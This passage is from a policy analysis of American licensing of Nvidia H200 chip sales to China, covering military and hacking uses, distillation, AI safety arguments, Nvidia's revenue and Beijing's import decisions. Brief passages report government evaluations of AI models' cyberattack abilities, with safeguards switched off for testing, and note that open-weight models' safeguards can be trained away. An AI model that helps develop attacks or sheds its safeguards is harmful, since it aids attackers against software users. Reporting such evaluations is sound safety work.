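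The list also has a different purpose from BIS's Entity List. Being listed bars a company from American defence contracts and damages its reputation, but Fortune notes that it has few other immediate legal effects. A reviewer can reasonably treat a listing as a reason to ask what the company sells to the PLA, but it does not establish that the company would put H200s to military use. So many large Chinese companies are on the list that it does little to separate risky buyers from ordinary ones.

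### Intelligence and hacking

Some hacking work needs only a few AI chips. According to WireScreen, a Cyberspace Force unit asked in January 2024 for servers with A100-class chips and required that they run hashcat, a program that cracks passwords by testing huge numbers of guesses. Another cyber unit sought A100s and A800s in 2023, along with security equipment from Cisco and three other American companies. WireScreen thinks the unit was probably building a range for practising attacks. McFaul and Bresnick found a similar request from a unit in Anhui province, which wanted a practice range that worked with DeepSeek and offered "intelligent attack".

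AI models that can find and exploit software flaws by themselves raise a larger worry. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this ability in both open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed models, which run only on their developers' terms. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

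Chinese models look weaker on the hardest tasks. In July 2026, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 scored 32% on 41 tasks about writing attacks on browser software, against 24% for GLM-5.2. But it never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, which the strongest comparison models managed on 20 tasks on average, according to TechInformed. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary user of those models would not get the same help.

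Extra chips would help a hacking agency mainly by letting it run more copies of a model at once to search more networks for weaknesses. The benefit depends on how good the model is, and a state agency would probably get priority on the chips China already has. The case for refusing a sale because of hacking is therefore strongest when the buyer trains models itself.

### Stronger Chinese models

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones vary with what the testers measure.

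| Comparison | Lag | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: Chinese models against American, overall ability | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | 2023 to December 2025 |
| CAISI: DeepSeek V4 Pro against the best American models, overall ability | About 8 months | April 2026 |
| Epoch AI: best open-weight models against best closed ones | 4 months on average | January to May 2026 |
| AISI: two Chinese open-weight models against closed ones, hacking skills | 4 to 7 months | 2026 |
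| Dan Wang's estimate: leading labs | 6 to 9 months | November 2026 |

*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, puts the gap at about 3%, the lowest on record. That need not contradict the table. If one model scores 95 on a test and another scores 92, the gap is about 3%, even if the leading lab took six months to gain those last three points. A gap measured in months is more useful to someone deciding on a chip sale because it indicates how long the United States would have a capability before China did. However, CAISI's figure leaves out any models that labs have not released.

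Chinese developers have been fairly open about lacking compute. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Selling H200s to China Is Unwise and Unpopular*, DeepSeek's paper on its V3.2 model makes clear that more compute would have produced a better model. Companies short of chips have an obvious reason to complain, but their complaints are also awkward for a government that presents its AI industry as self-reliant.

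### If China can copy American models

In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of using distillation to copy American models' abilities on an industrial scale. The six were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies as alleging that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The agencies also said Moonshot had drawn on 18 American models.

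The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* adds that the agencies disputed DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost because the figure left out the cost of the data DeepSeek had obtained this way. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", wording that does not accuse Beijing of ordering them. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

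Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with US ones. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason, but two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one of several factors, including better engineering and data. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports both views.

If the official is right, a chip ban looks less useful. Copying can take little material. In an example from the Reuters report, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

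But they started from a model that Alibaba had already trained on about 18 trillion tokens. If each of their examples was 5,000 tokens long, one pass through all of them would be 54 million tokens, about one 330,000th of the original training. Distillation improved the finished model with little additional computing, but it did not reduce the computing needed to build that model in the first place.

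Chinese companies also need chips to run the models they have copied. Distillation reduces this need somewhat, because developers often use it to give a small model some of a large one's skills, and small models need less computing power to run. But a small model cannot match everything the large one does. So copying makes a chip ban less effective at keeping Chinese models behind, but the ban remains fairly effective at limiting how widely China can use them.

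Copying may also get harder. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) that abilities copied through distillation may not last as American companies get better at detecting it. If he is right, selling chips would partly defeat the purpose of blocking distillation.

### Chinese cloud services abroad

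With enough H200s, Chinese companies could sell computing to customers in other countries, where American companies hope to dominate. The Atlantic Council raises this possibility, and McGuire, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects Chinese companies to offer state-subsidised data centres that are older but "good enough". Neither estimates how many customers might switch.

The threat does not seem imminent. Demand for chips inside China exceeds supply, so a company that obtained H200s would have plenty of customers at home. H200s are also much less cost-effective than Blackwells for running large models, so a Chinese provider would need large subsidies to undercut an American one. The concern is negligible at 10,000 chips, but would become serious if BIS approved several million or later allowed the sale of Blackwells.

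### Would denying chips make AI safer?

Some people who favour controls worry less about China itself than about AI that developers cannot control, or that helps someone kill a very large number of people. They want the leading developers to have time to be careful.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known version of this argument. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), he wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips to build, and that well-enforced controls could keep China from getting that many. He added that the American lead might be temporary, but could last if AI helped build better AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he described the lead as a buffer, because democracies could give up some of it to build powerful AI more carefully and still finish ahead. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs,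 so Amodei has a commercial interest in the policy, though that does not make the argument wrong.

American labs now lead by four to nine months, so one that delayed a model by half a year for safety work could use up most or all of that buffer. Large chip sales could shrink it further. At the rate of growth in training compute that McGuire reports, doubling the compute used to train a Chinese lab's next model would gain the lab almost six months, though this is only a rough guide.

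A lead over China also does not by itself make American companies careful. They are racing one another, and one that slowed down would lose customers to its American rivals long before a Chinese lab caught up. Amodei answers that laws and industry standards can restrain companies within democracies. If no such rules appear, the companies may keep racing and use none of the lead to take more care.

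Open weights strengthen the case for denying China chips. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping develop cyberattacks, and they blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models' safeguards did. A developer cannot recall weights once it has published them, and users can train the safeguards away. American labs usually reach a dangerous ability first, which gives defenders time to fix software and prepare before an open model has it. Selling fewer chips to the Chinese labs that publish weights should give defenders more time.

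Critics of denying China chips think it makes the AI race more dangerous. If Beijing believes that Washington wants a permanent advantage, it has strong reason to hurry, cut corners on safety and hide what it is doing. Amodei's suggestion that a temporary lead might become a lasting one could easily reinforce that belief. A reader replying to Mowshowitz compared the chip controls to the American embargo on Japan before Pearl Harbor. The reader argued that trade gives both countries a reason to stay at peace, and that China is less likely to endanger TSMC's factories in Taiwan if it benefits from what they make. On this view, the controls could raise the risk of nuclear war by enough to outweigh any benefit to AI safety.

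The embargo comparison is limited because Japan depended on American oil and was running short, whereas China makes some AI chips of its own. Recent events do not clearly support either side. American and Chinese officials discussed distillation in Chengdu in July 2026 despite years of controls, but Reuters reported that the Chinese side made no concrete commitments. Loosening the controls has not clearly led to cooperation either. When Trump allowed H200 sales in December 2025, McGuire complained that the United States got nothing in return.

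Supporters of denying China advanced chips also say that this gives Washington leverage to negotiate an AI safety agreement, because China wants the chips. That works only if Washington is willing to sell some in exchange. It would have nothing to offer under a ban that no president could lift, and it would lose that leverage if it sold the chips freely. Anyone who wants a safety agreement should therefore prefer controls that the government can relax in return for specific concessions, such as inspections or shared testing of dangerous models.

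### Questions to ask about a buyer

| Question | Answers that favour approval | Answers that favour refusal |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips, and where? | A few thousand, spread over many sites | Tens of thousands in one cluster |
| Does the buyer train leading models? | No; it runs small models for its own business | Yes, or it supplies a lab that does |
| Does it publish its models' weights? | No, or only those of weak models | Yes, including models with dangerous abilities and poor safeguards |
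| Does it rent out computing? | No, or it can identify every customer | Yes, and military users could buy time through a reseller |
| What does it sell to the PLA? | Ordinary goods, or nothing | Computing, AI systems or work for cyber units |
| Who owns it? | A known company with a long record | A new shell company, or one that has just changed its name and trade |
| What would it do without the chips? | Buy similar ones elsewhere | Cut back its training or its services |

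The last question can change the decision even when the answers to the others weigh against a sale. If a buyer could get the same computing power elsewhere, Nvidia loses a sale and the refusal protects very little. The table also separates companies that the Pentagon's list treats alike. BYD, a carmaker approved for 4,000 chips, would be a fairly easy case if it used them to design cars and factories. Tencent, approved for 150,000, develops its own models and rents out computing power, so an official would need good answers to nearly every question before approving the sale.

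## Counting the commercial gains and the costs to American buyers

An official also has to weigh what Americans would gain from a sale against what they would lose. Nvidia gains revenue and keeps customers, and the government collects 25% on each H200. American companies that want chips made from the same materials may have to wait longer for them.

### The case for selling

Jensen Huang, who co-founded Nvidia and ran it until November 2026, argued for years against giving up the Chinese market. In November 2025 he put its value at about $50 billion a year, according to VectorShift's summary of an earnings call. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes him telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the market was "a disservice to our country".

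Supporters of the sales also argue that extra customers help pay for research, since a new generation of chips costs billions of dollars to design before any are sold. ITIF, a Washington think tank, warns that lost revenue could reduce research and eliminate skilled jobs. But ITIF modelled a complete break between the American chip industry and China, which is a much bigger change than refusing to sell one product.

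Another part is about software. Programmers write code for Nvidia's chips using CUDA, its software platform, which includes large libraries of ready-made routines for AI. They have to convert and retune CUDA code before it runs well on Huawei's Ascend chips. Developers therefore prefer to write for the chips that most people have, and buyers prefer the chips with the most software. If Chinese developers move to Huawei's tools, Huawei could start to benefit from the same cycle. A popular open-weight Chinese model tuned first for Ascend would also give data centres in other countries a reason to consider Huawei. Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2026 lists a similar risk, that demand for its products could fall if developers run open models on competitors' platforms.

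Supporters of sales also worry that if Huawei had the Chinese market to itself, it could charge high prices, rely on customers to find bugs in its software, and spend the profits on better chips that it could later sell abroad.

The software argument is more useful to an official because acting on it takes far fewer chips. A programmer can learn CUDA on a single chip, so a few thousand in universities and software companies would do a lot to keep Chinese developers using CUDA. But any sales large enough to matter to Nvidia's finances would also shift the balance of computing power. Earning $50 billion a year, for example, would mean selling about 2.1 million H200s at $24,000 each. Together they would have more than twice the computing power of the chips Huawei is expected to produce in 2026.

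Chinese developers can also keep using CUDA on the Nvidia chips they already own or rent abroad. The new limits on remote access weaken this reply by making renting harder.

### What China has been worth to Nvidia

Nvidia's financial year ends in late January, so fiscal 2027 is mostly calendar 2026.

| Period | Revenue from China | Share of Nvidia's total | Controls at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
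| Fiscal 2024 | $12.3 billion, all products | 20% | A800 and H800 barred from October 2023 |
| Fiscal 2025 | $25.0 billion, all products | 19% | H20 on sale without a licence |
| Fiscal 2026 | $19.7 billion, all products | 9% | H20 needs a licence from April 2025 |
| February–April 2025 | $4.6 billion, H20 only | 10% | Sales stop on 9 April |
| August–October 2025 | About $50 million, H20 only | 0.1% | First H20 licences granted |
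| August–October 2026 | $2.4 billion, licensed Hopper only | 2% | H200 under case-by-case review |

The annual figures come from Nvidia's *Segment Information*, which sorts customers by headquarters location. That series starts after the first controls of October 2022. Nvidia's older accounts, which used billing addresses, show revenue from China falling from $7.1 billion in fiscal 2022 to $5.8 billion in fiscal 2023, though sales of gaming chips slumped worldwide in the same period.

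Nvidia's Chinese revenue doubled the year after the October 2023 controls, because the H20 was legal and demand for AI was soaring. The April 2025 requirement hurt sales much more. Even so, Chinese customers spent about $15 billion on products other than the H20 in fiscal 2026. Some of that was for gaming and car chips, and some was probably for data-centre equipment that Chinese companies used abroad or that Chinese server makers built into machines for foreign customers, since Nvidia warns that the end customer may be elsewhere. Nvidia's China revenue therefore overstates what the company would lose from a ban on selling AI chips to China.

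The April 2025 change was expensive partly because it was sudden. Nvidia sometimes places component orders that it cannot cancel, and manufacturing can take more than a year. When the government demanded a licence, the company was left with H20s, which were designed for China, and parts for them that few other customers wanted. Nvidia (2025) recorded a charge of $4.5 billion, almost as much as the H20 had brought in that quarter. The licences granted that August led to only about $60 million in sales by the end of the financial year. AMD had the same problem with its MI308 chip and took charges of about $800 million.

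H200 sales started slowly. In July 2026 Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that very few of the chips had reached China or Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported that Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, had each received about 10,000 by mid-August. The $2.4 billion quarter followed, and then Nvidia stopped shipping.

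That money made little difference to Nvidia. The company reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter, up 103% from a year earlier. Without the licensed Hopper sales, growth would have been 99%. Nvidia expects $130 billion in the next quarter, which is a week longer than usual, without any sales of data-centre chips to China (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026). On the call at which Kress confirmed the halt, the company raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 from 70% to about 75% (Kerravala, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, 2026).

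### Does Chinese revenue pay for research?

Nvidia's recent accounts give the research argument little support. The company spent about $12.9 billion on research and development in fiscal 2025 (9.9% of revenue) and about $18.6 billion in fiscal 2026 (8.6%). That spending grew by 44% while its Chinese revenue fell by 21%.

If Nvidia spent the same 8.6% of its licensed Hopper sales on research, sales of $2.4 billion would fund about $206 million of research. Huang's $50 billion would fund $4.3 billion a year. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in one quarter, about 1.5 times what it spent on research in all of fiscal 2026. With that much cash to spare, Nvidia can already pay for any research it thinks worthwhile, so extra money from China would probably go mostly to shareholders.

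The argument would be stronger if American cloud companies cut their spending sharply, because Nvidia would then have to choose between research and other costs, and a large second market would help. It is also stronger for smaller chip companies.

### What happened to earlier American suppliers

The evidence that controls have hurt other American companies is better. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) studied what happened to American suppliers when BIS put their Chinese customers on one of its lists, in a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report called *Securing Technological Leadership?* They collected the names of 732 Chinese organisations by hand from the Entity List and two smaller lists, then searched a commercial database of suppliers and customers and found that 92 of them had done business with a total of 358 American suppliers.

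They then looked at share prices around 250 listings between 2010 and 2022, which affected 156 suppliers. They used each supplier's earlier trading to predict how its shares would have moved without the news, and compared that with what happened. In the 20 days after a listing, the shares fell by an average of 2.5% more than predicted. That is $857 million for the average supplier, or about $130 billion for all 156. The total is a one-off fall in the companies' market value, not an annual loss of sales.

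The economists also compared suppliers' accounts over the three years before and after a listing with those of similar American companies that exported to China but had no listed customers. The affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their workforce by 6.6%. They dropped some Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, perhaps because they feared future controls, and did not replace the lost business with new customers in the United States or allied countries. Their capital spending did not fall significantly. The main results do not cover research spending, so they cannot be used to test the claim that controls deprive research of money.

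The choice of sample may make the losses in the accounts look larger. For this part of the study, Crosignani and colleagues left out 17 of the 156 cases because the first listing had not produced the supplier's worst share-price reaction. They wanted to exclude listings that barely affected the supplier, but this also tilts the sample towards companies that investors expected to suffer. They report that including every case gives similar but noisier results.

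These findings apply only partly to Nvidia. The suppliers in the study lost revenue because they could not replace their Chinese customers, whereas Nvidia's revenue from American customers rose by $72 billion in fiscal 2026, more than 13 times the fall in its revenue from China. The study also covers bans on selling to particular buyers, while the AI chip rules restrict a product. Taking 8.6% off Nvidia's sales would therefore not be a sound way to predict the effect of refusing a licence.

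The finding about how Chinese companies responded probably carries over better. Companies on the lists added new Chinese suppliers, and the total number of suppliers they used did not change significantly. That supports the worry about Huawei, although Huawei can meet only part of China's demand for now.

*Collateral Damage*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, suggests that controls may also put off buyers in other countries, who fear that Washington will restrict them next. It cites the New York Fed's finding that affected suppliers did not gain customers in allied countries. But buyers there may not have needed more of what the suppliers sold.

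### When a Chinese order delays an American one

If a factory can make only so many chips, selling one to a customer leaves fewer for others. Economists call the value of the best alternative use the opportunity cost. For every two H200s sold to China, the alternative might be one Blackwell for an American data centre.

The fraction comes from what goes into each chip. An H200 has one large processor die, the piece of silicon that does the calculating, and 141 gigabytes of HBM. A B300 has two dies of about the same size and 288 gigabytes of HBM. TSMC makes the dies for both chips on closely related production lines, and both chips use the same generation of HBM, so two H200s need about as much silicon and memory as one B300. The packaging differs somewhat, so TSMC may not be able to switch packaging capacity between them as easily.

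A sale to China delays an American order only if the two chips need the same scarce part and an American customer is ready to use the extra Blackwells. In November 2025 both conditions seemed to hold. According to VectorShift's summary, Nvidia described cloud companies as sold out and named memory and chip manufacturing among the limits on growth. But the summary also lists electricity and financing as limits, and a company whose new data centre has no power connection loses nothing if its chips arrive three months late.

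The cost to American buyers also depends on whether the chips have already been made. Because production can take more than a year, a licence granted today mostly affects chips that Nvidia has yet to order. Blocking the sale of finished chips does not recover the wafers and memory used to make them. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026, according to Reuters. Sending them on to China would not delay any Blackwell chips, though American companies might want the H200s themselves. The H20s that Nvidia wrote off in 2025 had an opportunity cost close to zero by then, since hardly anyone outside China would buy them.

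Hopper orders should also compete less directly with the chips that American labs want most as Nvidia moves to its next generation, Vera Rubin, which uses a newer manufacturing process and newer memory. Memory makers will still have to divide their factories between old and new products.

Over a few years, extra demand can also increase supply. If Chinese orders persuade SK Hynix or TSMC to build more capacity, American buyers face a delay rather than a permanent loss. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer, and Kress said its agreements run to the end of the decade. Nvidia may have enough supply for everyone, or it may be signing early because it expects shortages. BIS requires exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay American orders, but these figures alone would not show whether that was true.

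### A worked example: 100,000 H200s

A sale of 100,000 H200s is realistic, because American licences are understood to allow Chinese companies up to that many each, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). The example uses the rough prices given earlier, $24,000 for an H200 and $40,000 for a B300. The H200 sale is therefore worth $2.4 billion, and the government's 25% is $600 million.

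Nvidia can make the H200s for China and still fill every American order if supply is ample, but when supply is tight, making 100,000 H200s uses memory that would otherwise have gone into about 49,000 B300s.

| | Slack supply | Tight supply |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's sales to China | $2.4 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Government's 25% | $0.6 billion | $0.6 billion |
| B300s that American buyers forgo | None | 49,000 |
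| Nvidia's lost American sales | None | $2.0 billion |
| Nvidia's extra revenue if the Chinese buyer pays the 25% | $2.4 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Nvidia's extra revenue if Nvidia pays the 25% | $1.8 billion | –$0.2 billion |
| Compute China gains (H100-equivalents) | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Compute American buyers forgo (H100-equivalents, in FP8) | None | 111,000 |

When supply is tight, Nvidia gains little from the sale and may lose money, because it is mostly swapping one customer for another. Its main reason for selling would then be to keep Chinese developers and customers. But the result depends on the assumed price. At $30,000 for an H200, Nvidia would net about $0.3 billion even if it paid the 25% itself.

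The federal government's share is roughly what it collects in revenue in an hour, so the money would be a weak reason to approve an otherwise unwise sale.

The American loss is also small in proportion. The 111,000 H100-equivalents are about two days of Nvidia's 2026 output, while the 100,000 that China gains equal 11% of Huawei's output for the year. At this scale, the stronger objection to the sale is what China gains. But if supply stayed tight, three million H200s would use up the memory for about 1.5 million B300s, or roughly 15% of Nvidia's output for the year by computing power. Nvidia would probably serve the largest cloud companies first, leaving smaller companies and universities to wait. Gamers might wait too, since Nvidia already expected supply shortages to hold back its gaming sales in 2026.

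## Forecasting whether Beijing would buy, refuse or retaliate

A licence from BIS lets an American company sell a chip to China, but the Chinese government decides whether the buyer may import it. During 2026 Beijing let in far fewer H200s than Washington had approved. Officials therefore have to predict Beijing's decision to know what a licence would do. Beijing's conduct also helps test the popular argument that selling chips to Chinese customers would make them depend on American technology.

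### The dependence argument and the reply to it

Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Nvidia's Jensen Huang have argued that if the United States sells China chips that are worth buying but a generation or two behind its best, Chinese developers will keep writing software for Nvidia, and Huawei will lose customers whose money and feedback would help it improve. Lutnick told CNBC in July 2025 that Washington wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". Wang and Delach write in *Acceleration or Autonomy?* that the Trump administration defended H200 sales in similar terms, as "strategic obsolescence".

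Opponents reply that Beijing will build its own chip industry whatever Washington sells. Wang and Delach put Beijing's support for local chipmakers at up to $70 billion. If Huawei can count on that money and on customers the government steers towards it, American sales do it little harm, and China ends up with both imported and domestic chips.

### How much a sale really adds

Suppose China buys *q* chips, and each displaces a share *s* of its own speed in domestic chips. The net addition is *q*(1 − *s*). For example, *s* is 0.3 if buying 100 H200s leads Chinese customers to use 30 fewer H200s' worth of domestic chips.

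The value of *s* depends mostly on whether Chinese factories have unsold chips. When they sell everything they make, *s* is zero. Alibaba might cancel an order for Huawei's Ascends after getting H200s, but another company would buy the Ascends.

How many Chinese chips go unsold when a company buys H200s depends on how it budgets. A company with $2.4 billion to spend could buy 100,000 H200s or, at roughly $21,000 each, about 114,000 Ascend 910Cs. At peak speed, those 910Cs equal 90,000 H200s, so *s* is 0.9. If the 910C performs only 60% as well as an H100, as DeepSeek's researchers found, they equal 69,000 H200s and *s* is 0.69. For a company that needs a fixed amount of computing, *s* would be 1.

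Beijing could even make *s* negative. Wang and Delach report that it considered requiring buyers to take a quota of domestic chips with every H200 order. If Huawei had chips to spare, such a rule could make a buyer take Ascends it would not otherwise have bought.

| Case | *s* | Net addition from 100,000 H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese factories sell all they make | 0 | 100,000 |
| Unsold 910Cs, fixed budget, 60% performance | 0.69 | 31,000 |
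| Unsold 910Cs, fixed budget, peak speed | 0.90 | 10,000 |
| Unsold 910Cs, buyer needs a fixed amount of computing | 1 | 0 |
| Unsold 910Cs, quota adds domestic compute worth a quarter of the imports | –0.25 | 125,000 |

At present *s* is probably close to zero. Huawei can sell everything it makes, and Chinese buyers will pay a great deal for Nvidia's chips. By the end of October 2026 a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That is more than $100,000 per chip, including its share of the server. The figure comes from one unnamed person and an unofficial market, but few buyers would consider paying that much if they could easily get a 910C that performed nearly as well.

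This is a problem for the dependence argument. A sale can take customers from Huawei only if *s* is well above zero, in which case it would not add much compute. If *s* is near zero, the sale adds its full computing power, Huawei loses no business, and only the software part of the argument still holds. That part requires just a few thousand chips.

If China gets better at making HBM and its factories catch up with demand, *s* should rise, and sales would add less compute than they do now. Huawei might also export the chips it could no longer sell at home. China would then have less compute than otherwise, but Nvidia would face a new competitor abroad.

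### The longer run

A sale that does nothing to Huawei this year could still hurt it later if customers who get used to H200s do not come back. Suppose 100,000 H200s sold in 2026 left Huawei with less revenue and less user feedback, and so it made fewer chips in 2028. The drop in Huawei's output would offset the number of chips sold if it reached 100,000 H100-equivalents, about a tenth of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make that year using only Chinese memory.

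The break-even point is much higher if we measure compute as a share of the world's total, which has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, 100,000 H200s in 2026 are the same share of the total as about 1.1 million (100,000 × 3.3²) would be in 2028. Reaching the break-even point would then require Huawei to lose its entire projected output.

Which of those two counts to use depends on when compute matters most. Someone who thinks the next two years will decide who leads in AI should use the higher count, which makes selling look bad. But someone who expects the contest to last decades should care more about how strong Huawei will be in the 2030s, and could reasonably accept China having more H200s now to weaken Huawei later.

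But even the lower figure looks hard to reach. A sale of $2.4 billion is small beside $70 billion of state support, and Huawei's main problem is a shortage of HBM and manufacturing capacity, which more revenue cannot quickly fix. A bigger sale would hurt Huawei more, but it would also raise the threshold. If China bought 3 million H200s, Huawei would have to lose about three years of output at the 2028 rate to meet it. Feedback is harder for a government to replace than money, but Beijing can push companies to use Ascends, and has been doing so.

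### What Beijing did

The first test came in July 2025, when Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 again. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia that month over alleged "backdoor" security risks in the chip, which Nvidia denied. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying it. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remark about addiction had offended some of China's leaders. Nvidia sold very few H20s under its new licences.

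In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker Nvidia card that needed no American licence. Price may have mattered too. According to the Korean news report *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (권, 2026), Chinese companies had avoided the card because they thought it too expensive for what it could do. Nvidia has since discontinued the card, and its price in China has doubled.

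Beijing's treatment of the H200 was more flexible, and it changed during 2026.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Beijing authorises 400,000 H200s for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but no orders follow (Wang and Delach) |
| July | Officials tell companies that they may buy limited numbers, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total |
| 14 July | Kessler tells Congress of "minimal exports" so far |
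| August | ByteDance and Tencent have each received about 10,000 |
| August–October | Nvidia records $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales |
| Early November | Beijing has still not approved large imports (AsiaOne) |
| 17 November | Nvidia says it has stopped shipping |

The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reported that the July policy required each company to state how many chips it wanted and why. Beijing wanted the companies to use H200s for training and to prefer Chinese processors for inference, according to AsiaOne. That rule is sensible for a government that wants compute without depending on foreign suppliers, because it admits foreign chips for the work that Chinese ones do badly and reserves the rest of the market for Huawei, which keeps *s* low.

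The later purchases are hard to count. At $24,000 per chip, the $2.4 billion in licensed sales that Nvidia recorded that quarter works out at about 10,000 H200s for each of the roughly ten companies that BIS had approved by May, which matches the reports of 10,000 chips apiece. Reuters's report that 600,000 chips were waiting in Hong Kong, which came from two unnamed people, is harder to reconcile with those sales. That many chips would be worth $14.4 billion, six times what Nvidia recorded, and Kessler had told Congress in July that very few had reached even Hong Kong. Nvidia may have moved chips that it had not yet counted as sold, or Reuters's sources may have been wrong.

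Chinese companies may still be able to use chips that Beijing keeps out of the mainland. James reported in August that most of each company's American allowance must stay outside the mainland, so a company could presumably install those chips in data centres abroad. On this record, a reviewer who approves 100,000 H200s for one Chinese company should expect about 10,000 to enter the mainland soon, and should ask where the company plans to put the rest.

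Nvidia's unexplained halt in November is weaker evidence about Beijing than it seems, because Washington tightened its rules on remote access the same week.

Chinese companies still want American chips. By October 2026 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's new RTX PRO 5500 cards, worth over $35 billion at list price, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). The card performs about as well as the RTX Pro 6000D that Chinese companies avoided a year earlier, and the companies mainly want it for inference. 권 puts total Chinese orders above 6 million, about twice as many as Nvidia can make for the whole world in 2027.

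Those orders overstate demand, because customers who expect a shortage often ask for more than they need. *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia may fill only 5% to 10% of the orders. At 10%, the three companies would get about 300,000 cards. They are still evidently willing to buy American chips for the work that Beijing would like Huawei's chips to do, but it is unclear whether Beijing will let all the cards in.

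### The argument inside China

Chinese newspapers have debated the purchases fairly openly, and Wang and Delach compared the coverage. The case for buying starts from China's shortage of advanced chips. In July 2025 People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, ran an interview acknowledging that the chip Nvidia could then sell to China was not good enough to train trillion-parameter models. Securities Times, a financial newspaper, wrote that the H100 and H200 were still better for heavy training.

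Writers who opposed buying worried most about supply. Washington halted H20 sales without warning in April 2025, after Chinese companies had built systems around the chip. Economic Daily, a state newspaper, argued in December 2025 that a temporary loosening could not restore trust, and noted that domestic chips had entered official procurement lists. The People's Daily interview warned that Nvidia uses CUDA to lock customers in and called for Chinese programming tools.

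State newspapers write partly to persuade, and their readers include Chinese companies that would rather buy from Nvidia, so the articles are better evidence of the official line than of what Chinese leaders privately think. Still, that line is consistent with how Beijing has acted and with much of what Sacks and Lutnick believe about CUDA.

That agreement is a problem for American supporters of sales. If Beijing also thinks that Nvidia's software creates dependence, it will limit imports to a level at which it considers the dependence harmless, and the sales it accepts will tend to be those that least serve Washington's purpose. Sacks had seen the problem by January 2026, when he said that China was "rejecting" the H200 and outfoxing the American strategy, according to a Bloomberg headline cited in Roy's *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026).

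If Beijing is in a hurry for compute, it might underestimate how hard it will be to leave CUDA later. But customers will depend on a supplier only if they trust it to keep supplying them. American officials have changed the terms for the H20 or H200 several times since April 2025, and each interruption gives Chinese companies another reason to switch to Huawei.

### Did earlier controls push China to innovate?

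Some supporters of sales go further and say the controls created Huawei's opportunity. The New York Fed study gives this some support, since the listed companies seem to have replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones. But its data do not show whether the replacements were as good, and nearly all the listings came before the AI chip controls.

In a working paper covering the first two decades of this century, the economists Pengfei Han, Wei Jiang and Danqing Mei measured technological separation by how often American and Chinese patents cited each other, relative to patents from their own country. They found that when a field became more separate, Chinese companies produced more patents but became less productive and lost market value. This is an association across technologies, and separation can have many causes besides American controls. Patent counts are also a poor measure of quality,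 especially in China, where local governments long paid companies to file.

The effect of the chip controls is harder to isolate, because BIS tends to restrict companies that are already advancing quickly, and Beijing subsidises many of them. If their research spending rises after BIS lists them, the cause might be the controls, the subsidies or plans they already had. A fair comparison would require similar companies with neither controls nor subsidies, and there are few of those.

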